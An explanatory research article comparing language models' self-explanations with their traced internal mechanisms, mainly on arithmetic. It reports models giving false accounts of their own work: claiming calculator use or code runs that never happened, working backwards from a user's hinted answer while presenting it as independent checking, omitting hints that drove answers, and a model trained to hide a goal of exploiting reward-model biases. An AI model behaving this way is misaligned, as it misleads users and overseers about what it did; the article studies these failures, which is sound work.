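# Do language models know how they computed an answer? Their accounts compared with their mechanisms

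## How a model's account of its computation can be checked

Large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, nearly always give a fluent explanation when asked how they arrived at an answer. The explanation is generated text, like the answer, and may describe either the computation that produced the answer or how a person would usually do the task. Readers cannot tell which from the wording alone. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, can now sometimes find out by examining the computation itself.

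In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, to add two numbers. They then asked it, "Briefly, how did you get that?" The reply described the school method of carrying the one, but the circuits they had traced for that sum worked differently. To judge the reply, they needed both the model's *account*, meaning its explanation of how it had produced the answer, and the *mechanism*, the internal computation that caused the answer. They could get the account by asking one question. To find the mechanism, they had to train a second, more readable network to stand in for parts of the first, and a practised researcher then needed an hour or two to work out the mechanism in outline for a typical prompt.

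Older AI systems' answers were easier to explain. MYCIN, a rule-based medical program of the 1970s, had an explanation facility. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that a system of this kind can display the rule it has executed. A language model has no written rule to display. Its developers design the training procedure, but the network develops its own strategies during training. Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes those strategies as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

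### Inside the network

Nearly all current assistants use an architecture called the transformer. It handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position gets a vector, a long list of numbers, and this vector passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at one position. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave the rest of it in place, so the vector works as a running total. Researchers call it the *residual stream*. With some rescaling steps left out, Barez and colleagues write the update at layer $\ell$ as

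$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it leaves the previous layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, and one token follows from those probabilities. One such run is a *forward pass*. The new token joins the text and the next pass begins. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its *activations*.

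At each position, a language model's attention mechanism combines information from that position and earlier ones, giving each a weight. When a user asks how the model got its answer, the model can use its activations at earlier positions, including the one where it produced the answer, as well as the words of the conversation. The architecture so allows the model's account to draw on real information about the computation.

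However, the layer in which an intermediate result first appears limits the model's ability to report it. Attention in layer 30 receives the output of layer 29 from earlier positions. If a result first appears in layer 50 of a 60-layer model, only the last ten layers at later positions can receive it, which leaves few layers for turning it into words. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) similarly suggests, based on a different set-up, that accurate reports may require a model to store the relevant information in early enough layers for the mechanisms that produce verbal descriptions to use it.

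### Tools for establishing a mechanism

Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" for the organisation of activations and transformations that together produce a behaviour. To describe a mechanism, researchers look for *features*, which are patterns in the activations that represent something recognisable, such as the state of Texas. They rarely describe it in terms of single neurons, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers mainly use three kinds of tool, which support claims of very different strength.

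A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. Success on new examples is evidence that the activations contain this information. However, the probe may have learned a correlated property, such as how common a word is rather than its part of speech, and a sufficiently complex probe can compute the property itself. A common safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. Even a clean result shows only that the information was available when the model answered. The model may not have used it, since it could be left over from an earlier step and play no part in later layers.

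To show that a model used the fact, researchers intervene. They change some activations in the middle of a forward pass, let the rest of the pass run normally, and compare the output with the undisturbed one. For a part $S$ of the network and an input $x$, the effect is

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\tilde{h}_S$ is the substitute activation, often taken from a run on a different input, and $M$ is a score, such as how strongly the model favours the right answer over a wrong one. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They then suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the output changed to "Sacramento".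 That would be hard to explain if the model had merely memorised the sentence about Dallas. The model represents the state as an intermediate step between the city and the capital, and its answer depends on that representation.

Negative results are weaker evidence, because networks often contain backup routes to the same result. The model may have been using a piece of information even if removing it leaves the output unchanged. Positive results can also mislead about the size of an effect. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how the model declines questions about people it does not recognise, they had to strengthen features far beyond their normal level to get interesting effects. They took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

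Probes and interventions both require researchers to guess what to look for, and *attribution graphs* are a way of generating that guess. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Researchers train a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of features of which only a few are active at any moment. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has up to 30 million features. For a given prompt, they then add correction terms wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's, and hold the attention weights at their values from the original run. The result reproduces the model's output exactly, and the direct influence of one feature on another is the source feature's activation times the weight of the link. A graph of all these influences can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Pruning with the default settings cuts the number of nodes roughly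 tenfold and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. Researchers then label the remaining features, group similar ones and identify the main paths.

The graph is incomplete in several ways. The substitute model may produce the same output as the original through a different mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues follow up with interventions in the original model. The method holds attention weights fixed, so the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. Each graph covers the production of only one token. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from those successes. The published cases are therefore evidence that a given mechanism exists, but not of how common it is.

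At first, only Anthropic could make such graphs of its own models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released code for making them for models whose weights anyone can download. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath have since presented replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups. Outsiders studying closed models still depend on what the developer chooses to publish.

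### Accounts that come before the answer and accounts that come after

The model in the Dallas example answers without writing out any steps. Models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is usually called *chain of thought* and is called *written working* here. Each token of written working becomes part of the input to every later pass, so the working can help produce the answer. An *after-the-fact account*, which the user requests once the model has answered, cannot have contributed to that answer.

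Written working and after-the-fact accounts need different tests. With written working, a researcher can alter a step and see whether the final answer changes. If it does not, the model may not have used the working, or it may have had another route to the same answer. Altering an after-the-fact account would reveal nothing, because the model had already given its answer. The researcher instead changes the factor that the account names, either in the prompt or in the activations, and checks whether the answer changes as the account implies. This is a *counterfactual test*. Written working also needs this test for the steps it leaves unexplained. A model may write that 12 times 7 is 84 and use the 84 in its next line, but the multiplication took place inside forward passes, and the written line does not show how it was done.

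### Plausible, faithful and grounded

An account is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing, and *faithful* if it matches the mechanism it describes. Suppose a man drives to a friend's house along the river and tells his friend that he wanted to avoid the roadworks in the centre. His account is plausible, because the roadworks exist and the friend has no reason to doubt him. But it is unfaithful, because he had forgotten about the roadworks and turned off at the river only because he used to drive that way to work every morning.

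Faithfulness comes in degrees. Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its answer about Dallas by saying that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The intervention with California would support this account, but the attribution graph also contains links from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas, so the account would describe one path and omit another. Any explanation short enough to read probably has to leave out some of the computation. Barez and colleagues also cite work suggesting that some internal computations have no faithful description in ordinary language.

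An account can be correct by luck. A month later, the same driver is asked which way he went home on a particular evening. He doesn't remember the drive, but says "the ring road" because that is how people get to his part of town, and he happens to be right. He would have given the same answer if he had gone through the centre. His account is faithful but not *grounded*, because the event it describes played no part in causing it. Atkinson and colleagues draw this distinction for language models and reserve the word "introspection" for reports that are both accurate and grounded. They call a model whose reports are accurate but not grounded a "correct confabulator".

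A model may give a *reconstructed account*, one that it infers from general knowledge of how such tasks are done. Comparing the account with the model's behaviour will not reveal this as long as the model's guesses are good. To test whether an account is grounded in the process it describes, one has to change that process and see whether the account changes with it, or show that the same internal cause drives both the behaviour and the report. This standard is demanding, but anyone who wants to rely on accounts in unusual cases needs it, because reconstructed accounts tend to go wrong where the model's method departs from the usual one.

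A model has *privileged access* if it can use information about its own states that an outside observer could not get from its text. The natural test is whether the model predicts or describes itself better than a second model does, given the same text. In their survey, Barez and colleagues find evidence on both sides. Some models can at times detect a concept that researchers have planted in their activations, and networks trained to describe another model's activations usually do better when they start as copies of that model. But Song and colleagues found that models were no better at judging their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is, than at judging that of other models. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems fair,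 and it means that researchers have to establish access separately for each kind of report.

### Where a false account can come from

When an account is false, the simplest explanation is that the model had no access to the process. The information may never have reached a place where the network could put it into words. Lindsey and colleagues favour this sort of explanation for the sum. The model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately, and nothing required its explanation to match its method.

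A model may also give an inaccurate account because it has access to the right information but no habit of reporting it. Training rewards text that resembles human explanations and that people find helpful, and a stock explanation can be both. Barez and colleagues list several studies in which models reported their objectives and tendencies more accurately after being trained to do so, and infer that some failures come from current training and from how people ask the question. However, such training might give the model new access to the information rather than teach it to report what it could already access. If a little training on one kind of report also improves other kinds, a missing habit becomes the more likely explanation.

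The remaining source is concealment. Marks and colleagues built a model with the hidden goal of exploiting supposed biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's responses during training. One of these biases was favouring poems that end with a rhyme about the poem itself. The training also penalised the model for mentioning the biases, and it left them out of its replies when asked about its motives. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the biases inside the model that was active in all 100 short dialogues they tested, but in only one of the same texts without the dialogue format. When they suppressed this and related features after one poem, the probability of an added rhyme about the poem fell from about 48% to about 12%. So the model was using a representation that it had been trained to leave out of its accounts. The penalty was enough to produce this omission,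 so explaining it doesn't require an intention to deceive in the human sense.

These sources of error are hard to tell apart from the outside, because each can produce the same fluent but false paragraph. Rephrasing the question is of limited help. An account that changes with the phrasing is suspect, but a stock explanation or a trained omission can stay the same. The remedy also depends on the source. If the model lacks access to its computation, more questioning is useless and only measurement from outside will work. If it lacks only the habit of reporting that computation, training may help. If it is concealing something, its denial must also be checked, which is why Barez and colleagues hold that self-report alone can never establish that a model has no hidden objective.

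## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and how it says it did

Addition is a good first case because nearly everyone knows one method for it in detail. A pupil who adds 36 and 59 on paper adds the ones to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1 to the tens column, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its answer described this method, but its circuits computed the sum in a different way.

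### Two routes to 95

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The model writes 95 as a single token, so it has to determine both digits in one forward pass. Features at each number represent its last digit, exact value and rough size. At the equals sign, the model combines these properties along separate paths.

One path tracks approximate size. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. A second path tracks only last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 feeds a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which feeds a feature for sums that end in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also found a third path of medium precision.

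All the paths influence how strongly the model favours each possible answer. The "near 92" path supports numbers close to 92, and the "ends in 5" path supports 85, 95 and 105 alike. Only 95 gets strong support from both. The estimate doesn't need to be precise, because 95 is the closest number ending in 5 to any estimate between 90 and 100. Almost no features represent the complete answer until the very last layers.

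The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs such entries at all. A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs is high enough. Write $f(a,b)$ for how far that sum lies above the threshold when the model adds $a$ and $b$. The two numbers contribute separately, so

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

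A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so its input must be positive for both. But if each digit contributes to that input separately, the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. At least one of the latter two must then be positive, and the feature would also be active for a wrong sum. The network therefore cannot get from two digits to their sum in one step and needs intermediate features for particular combinations of digits.

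To see what each feature responds to, the researchers ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with both numbers between 0 and 99. They recorded the feature's activity at the equals sign and plotted it on a square, with a along one side and b along the other. A feature for a number near 57 makes a band parallel to one side. A feature for sums near 92 makes a diagonal band, because pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal, and the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 makes a grid of points ten apart. These labels are more reliable than usual because the plot covers every case of two-digit addition, whereas researchers usually have to label a feature from a sample of the texts that activate it.

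Ameisen and colleagues then reversed the sign of chosen features in Claude itself. Reversing the features for the last digit 6 suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the features for "near 92" mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones place. By the same logic, reversing the features for the last digit 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91, and the researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers. When they reversed the features for rough size, the size path failed and the last-digit path kept working.

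The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model predicts the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. Their graph for this prediction contained five features recognisable from the plain sums, as well as features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. When they replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model evidently uses some of the same features for addition whether or not the sum is written out.

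### The account and the check on it

Lindsey and colleagues told the model to answer in one word, and it replied "95". When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9.

To check whether the model used the same method in the chat as after "calc:", the researchers made a second graph, for the token "95" in the chat, and found the same input, lookup and sum features. This ties the mechanism to the answer that the model went on to explain. The second graph does not cover the explanation itself, so finding out why the model wrote "carried" would take another graph, made for that word.

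The model learned to give such explanations, Lindsey and colleagues suggest, by imitating those in its training text, separately from learning to add.

### How other models add

Researchers outside Anthropic have studied addition in open models, with other tools. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with the way models represent numbers. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three models with six to eight billion parameters, they could describe the activations for a number $a$ as

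$$h_a = C\,B(a)^T, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right],$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a matrix $C$ that they fitted to the data. The first entry grows steadily with $a$, and each later pair goes round in a circle. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a screw thread.

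They propose that the models add by turning these circles like the hands of a clock, and call the method the "Clock" algorithm. On the circle with period 10, the number 36 lies at six tenths of a turn, or 216°, and 59 at nine tenths, or 324°. Together they make 540°, which is one full turn and another 180°. On a dial with ten marks, the hand now points to 5. A network could do this with the identity

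$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

which gives $(-0.809)(0.809) - (-0.588)(-0.588) \approx -1$, the cosine of 180°. The circle with period 100 puts the sum at 95 hundredths of a turn, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart there, compared with 36° on the ten-mark dial. A slightly inaccurate reading of the large circle is enough for the tens, and the small one supplies the last digit. The full turn that the small dial drops is the 1 that a pupil would carry. In the Clock algorithm, nothing passes it on.

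The evidence for the helix is strong. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's activations for one of the numbers with their fitted helix and measured how much of the model's support for the right answer this restored. The helix scored 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the original activations and 3.1 for a polynomial curve. They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But they could not isolate the step that multiplies sines and cosines, so it remains a hypothesis that the models use the identity above. They also say the Clock may be only one of several methods within a model.

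*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder, and together they favour the right answer. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for these neurons in three Llama-3 models and found a shared set active in plain arithmetic, Python code and word problems. They then tested problems that Llama-3-8B solved as code or as a word problem but got wrong as plain arithmetic, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the errors, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. The copied activations may already have contained the finished answer,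 so the experiment is better evidence of where the model represents the result than of how it computes it. The finding is still consistent with the *Polymer* citation example in Claude.

A third description is closer to school arithmetic. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for ones, tens and hundreds. While a model computed 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activations of its ones group with those from 261 + 512 = 773, and the answer became 573. In Llama 3 8B, such replacements changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for the ones, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates in the much larger Llama 3 70B were about half as high. However, these tests used only sums without carries, in which each column can be added independently.

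Carries are the hard part for a model that adds column by column, because it writes its answer from left to right, and the first digit can depend on a carry from columns it has not yet reached. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, in *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), propose that models look only one digit ahead. With two numbers, this is nearly always enough. If the digits in the next column add up to 10 or more, there will be a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, there will not. Only a sum of exactly 9 leaves the carry uncertain, which happens one time in ten with random digits. With three numbers, the uncertain sums are 8, 9, 18 and 19, which make up a fifth of all cases. If models do look only one digit ahead, they should therefore make more errors as the list of numbers grows, mostly digits that are off by one. They should also have trouble with sums such as 77778 + 22222, where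 a carry runs through the whole number. Quirke and Barez found failures of this kind in a one-layer network they trained on five-digit addition, according to *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024).

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a different explanation for such errors. They had Qwen3-4B, which writes numbers one digit at a time, add three ten-digit numbers. With a probe on the last layer, they could read the carry into a column with 97% accuracy. But the model appears to represent it as a continuous quantity,

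$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots,$$

where $r_j$ is the sum of the digits $j$ columns further to the right. The true carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. For the tens column of 36 + 59, $\Phi$ is 15/10, or 1.5, and the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues suppose that the model's estimate of $\Phi$ contains random noise, so that errors should cluster where $\Phi$ is close to a whole number. They do, and the best fit puts the standard deviation of the noise at about 0.05.

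With that much noise, the third column to the right hardly matters, since it adds at most 0.027. The noisy estimate and the one-digit lookahead therefore predict many of the same errors, but they differ when the next column adds up to 9. A model with one-digit lookahead must then make the same guess whether the column after that adds up to 0 or to 15, so it always gets one of them wrong. On Wen and colleagues' theory, $\Phi$ is about 0.90 when that column adds up to 0 and 1.05 when it adds up to 15, and their formula gives error rates of roughly 2% and 16%.

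Wen and colleagues could also change the digit that Qwen3-4B wrote by pushing its last-layer activations towards those typical of a higher carry. This is limited evidence for a carry, because the target activations were also those of the next digit up, and last-layer activations that resemble those for a 5 will tend to produce a 5 whatever led to them. In a more informative test, they combined a probe's reading of the column sum with the true carry, and 96% of the digits came out right. With the true column sum and a probe's reading of the carry, only 90.5% did, which shows that the model's information about the carry is less accurate than its information about the column sum.

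These studies disagree partly because they look at different things. A circle with period 10 and a set of neurons for last digits can be two descriptions of the same thing, and Ameisen and colleagues regard Claude's features as coarse and fine versions of the Clock scheme. They add that some important features, such as one for sums that start with 9, do not fit it. How a model splits numbers into tokens also matters. Claude writes a two-digit sum as a single token and can use an estimate to get the tens digit, but Qwen3-4B has to write one digit at a time. The studies still disagree about where the tens digit comes from. In the work on digit groups it comes from the tens column, and in Claude it comes from the size of the whole sum. None of these studies found a model that adds the ones first and then carries a 1 to the tens.

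### How far the account is wrong

Claude's account is partly correct, since the model does combine 6 and 9 to get a final digit of 5. But anyone who explains this sum will mention the 6 and the 9, even if they know nothing about Claude's activations, so the match is not evidence that Claude had access to its own activations.

One could defend the rest of the account as a true but less detailed description. Many processors compute their carries in parallel with a special circuit, and engineers still say that they carry. If "carried the 1" means only that the ones digits made the tens digit a 9 instead of an 8, then it is true of Claude. Its estimate of 92 comes from numbers near 36 and 60, not from 30 and 50, so it already includes the size of the ones digits. Claude uses this estimate to decide between 85 and 95, as a pupil would use the carry.

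The account is more specific than that, though. It gives a sequence in which 15 comes first, the 1 comes out of the 15, and the tens digit comes out of 3 + 5 + 1. In symbols, the school method computes

$$c = \left\lfloor \frac{6+9}{10} \right\rfloor = 1, \qquad \text{tens digit} = 3 + 5 + c = 9,$$

so that the ones can affect the tens only through $c$. This has consequences that a researcher can test. Suppose one replaces the feature for 6 and 9 with a feature for 1 and 2, which add up to 3 and leave nothing to carry. If Claude carried, $c$ would become 0 and the answer would be 83. If it combines an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 3, the answer will be 93. The change from 1995 to 1998 cannot decide between the two methods, because 9 + 9 carries a 1 just as 6 + 9 does.

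Another result helps to show whether the model estimates the sum or carries as a pupil would. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for 6 and 9, the model's answers spread over a range of 5, as they would if an estimate had lost its last digit. A pupil who had lost the result of the ones column would still know that the tens digit was 8 or 9, but would have no reason to prefer 94 to 99. The two methods should also lead to different errors, because forgetting the carry turns 95 into 85 and never into 105, whereas an estimate can be too low or too high.

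The graph may have missed a carry, because the substitute model behind it reproduces Claude's activations with an average error of about 22%. Such graphs also leave out attention computations, which a later Anthropic post on the Transformer Circuits Thread aimed to add. Wen and colleagues could read a carry from Qwen3-4B, so a probe might find one in Claude. The interventions make it unlikely that such a carry contributes much to the answer, because a second complete route should have kept the answer at 95. A weak contribution remains possible, because reversing a feature pushes the model away from the right answer, and that push could have outweighed it.

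There is far less evidence about the account than about the mechanism. The researchers tested the mechanism with thousands of sums and several interventions, but the published account is one reply from one model to one question. It cannot show how often Claude 3.5 Haiku answers this way, or whether a differently worded question would have led it to mention estimates. The question was also ambiguous, because "How did you get that?" can be a request to justify the result, and a person who had done the sum at a glance might well respond with the school method. Claude's reply is a correct proof that 36 + 59 is 95, but as a report of how the model computed the answer, it is right about the last digit and wrong about how the model reached the tens digit.

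### When the model writes the carry down first

The same words can have a different role when they come before the answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied carries in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers have released versions from successive stages of training. Dalton compared the version trained on example answers, the version trained further on preferences between answers, and the final version, which was also trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. The models added two-, four- and six-digit numbers, either giving only the answer or working step by step.

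Dalton first probed the activations for carries. At the end of the prompt, the probes correctly identified the carry into a column in 71% of cases for the earliest version and 74% for the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the written working, they did hardly better than such guessing. The activations therefore contained information about carries before the working began, but the probes detected it much less reliably than in Qwen3-4B, where Wen and colleagues had probed as the model wrote the digit.

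Dalton next tried to change the carry in pairs of four-digit sums where flipping one carry should change one digit of the answer and leave the others alone. An intervention succeeded only if the model then gave the whole predicted answer. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing them in random directions. A second method learns which part of the activations to exchange between two sums. On 64 new pairs, it produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) with the earliest version and eight pairs (12.5%) with the final one. The third method copied activations from one sum to the other at the eight tokens just before the column's calculation, and it worked in 0 of 64 cases.

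Olmo-3 may still have an internal carry. The carry may be spread over more tokens or layers than Dalton changed. Its direction may also depend on context. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) reports that directions for editing a digit in one context fail in another until researchers rotate them to fit. Dalton also made the second and third kinds of change in the middle of written working, where the model could perhaps still read the carry from an earlier line. Dalton notes that Baeumel and colleagues had a similar problem when their digit groups failed to adjust carries properly.

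Accuracy also gives some hints about the method. When Dalton asked for the digits of the answer from right to left, the order in which a pupil finds them, the final version's accuracy fell from 86% to 57%. A model that carried digits internally might do better in this order, although the format is also unfamiliar and the two sets of sums were different. A model that looks only one digit ahead should fail on long chains of carries, but these were the easiest type of problem, and every version got at least 97% of them right. However, Dalton constructed these sums specially, and the model may have seen some of them before. One of them, 9999 + 1, appears in its published training data.

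The model clearly used the carries it had written down. Dalton let the final version begin its working on four-digit sums, then blocked its attention to chosen lines while it continued. Blocking only the line that applies a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", changed the corresponding digit barely more often than blocking a random line. The previous line had often already stated the carry, so Dalton blocked both. The share of correct answers then fell from 93% to 54%, compared with 79% when Dalton blocked a random pair of lines. Other digits also went wrong, and the model more often failed to finish, so the missing carry cannot explain the whole drop. Olmo-3 wrote "carry the 1" as a step towards its answer, whereas Claude already had its answer when it described carrying and, as far as anyone has been able to trace, had not carried.

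A wrong written step can still influence the answer. Dalton found ten sums that both the earliest and the final version solved without any working, but that the earliest version had got wrong when it wrote out its working. When Dalton gave both versions this working to continue from, the earliest version repeated the wrong answer all ten times. The final version repeated it seven times and got the right answer the other three.

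## Written working that was invented or built backwards from a hint

Olmo-3's written carries helped produce its answers. But a step can influence an answer without showing how the model produced that step. When a model writes that the square root of 0.64 is 0.8, a reader will assume it worked out a square root. Lindsey and colleagues made attribution graphs for three such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One step came from the calculation it named, one was apparently a guess, and one came from an answer the user had suggested.

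### A square root and two cosines

Each problem required Claude to find a number and multiply it by 5 on the way to the answer. When the number was the square root of 0.64, Claude's written working for finding it was faithful, because the graph showed Claude taking the square root of 64, which is 8, and writing 0.8.

In the other two problems the number was the cosine of 23423, which is much harder. Cosines repeat every $2\pi$, so one can subtract 3,727 full turns and look up what is left:

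$$23423 - 3727 \times 2\pi \approx 5.568, \qquad \cos(5.568) \approx 0.755.$$

This takes a long multiplication with many digits of $\pi$, and Claude 3.5 Haiku cannot do it, at least not directly.

When the user offered no answer, Claude wrote that it was using a calculator and then stated a value. It had no calculator, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting" in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used the word for talk that is indifferent to the truth. They allow that the graph may have missed something. The model might, for instance, have favoured digits that are common in cosines. For a random angle, the cosine $x$ has the density

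$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{1-x^2}},$$

which is highest near 1 and −1. About 29% of angles have a cosine whose first decimal is 9, and only about 6% have one whose first decimal is 0. A guess that drew on this would be better than a blind one, but it would still have nothing to do with 23423.

In the last problem, the user mentioned having worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph shows where that number came from. Features for the suggested 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 fed features for dividing by 5, and the model in effect solved

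$$5x = 4, \qquad x = \tfrac{4}{5} = 0.8.$$

The written working presents the steps in the opposite order. It starts with a cosine of 0.8 and multiplies by 5 to get 4, so it seems to check the user's answer independently. If the angle is in radians, 0.8 happens to be the correct cosine to one decimal place. A reader with a calculator might well accept the line, although five times the true cosine is about 3.8. Claude also wrote 0.8 in the other problem, but there it computed the number as the square root of 0.64 instead of working back from a hint.

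Lindsey and colleagues tested the backward route by suppressing each group of features in it. Every time, the features further along became less active. Suppressing the features for "4 / 5 → 0.8" or for writing an 8 made the model less likely to begin its response with 8. Suppressing those for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 moved the response away from 0.8.

The researchers also changed the answer that the user suggested in the cosine and square-root problems. Claude's working on the cosine always ended at the suggested number. To end at 3, for example, it would need a cosine of 0.6. On the square root, Claude second-guessed itself somewhat but always took the root of 64 to be 8 and finished with the correct answer. This check is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on how the researchers labelled any feature, and anyone with access to the model could repeat it.

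The graphs do not show why the model attended to the suggested 4. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that features for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user) or for using hints may be involved. They also call the problems somewhat artificial and say they had a clear guess about what they would find. An auditor looking for a false step in pages of ordinary working would not have such a guess.

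A comment on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* compares the hinted problem with how Claude writes rhyming verse, where it chooses the last word first and then writes a line that leads to it. Working backwards is a good way to write a poem and often a good way to solve an equation, but it misleads here because the written working presents the resulting 0.8 as the value of a cosine.

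### Code that o3 had no means to run

Before OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the research organisation Transluce tested an early version of the model that had no tool for running code. *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version often claimed to have run code, a more elaborate case of what Claude did with the calculator. Without the tool, these claims had to be false, so showing this didn't require an attribution graph.

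The researchers held some of the conversations themselves and left others to automated investigators, which are language models instructed to draw out a certain kind of behaviour. They then used Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing large collections of transcripts, to search for actions that the model could not have taken.

The model often defended its claims when users questioned them. In one conversation, it gave a large number that it said was prime and described the program and tests it said it had used to find it. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying error and kept saying that the program had existed. In another conversation, it said it had done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the figures into its reply.

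Chowdhury and colleagues found such claims more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its GPT models. The reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning to write long working before they answer. The researchers therefore looked for causes in how OpenAI trains and runs these models. If training rewards only correct final answers, a model gets no reward for saying that it cannot do something. A model trained with a code tool may also continue to describe using the tool when it is absent.

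Their most interesting suggestion is that the model could no longer access its earlier working. OpenAI's system removed the written working of each turn from the conversation before the next turn began. When a user asked how the model had found its prime, both the working and the activations at those positions were gone, so the model had to base its account on its own short reply and on what usually happens in such cases.

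Transluce could not retrain o3 to test these hypotheses. Its investigators were also looking for false claims, so the transcripts cannot be used to estimate how common the behaviour was in ordinary use. According to OpenAI's system card, the released o3 could run Python and use other tools. With that version, the claim "I ran this in Python" could be true or false, and a user would have to check the record of tool calls to know.

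### Hints that the working leaves out

Researchers showed that written working could omit a hint before they could trace a hint's effect inside a network. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks and added a cue that had nothing to do with the right answer. The cue was either a remark from the user that a certain option seemed right or a set of worked examples at the start of the prompt that all had (A) as their answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models argued for the wrong options as if on their merits. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported an answer favoured by the cue, and only one of them mentioned the cue.

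Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question with and without a hint, and kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option. The hint must have caused the switch in most of these cases. The hints included a professor's supposed opinion and an answer key in the prompt's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

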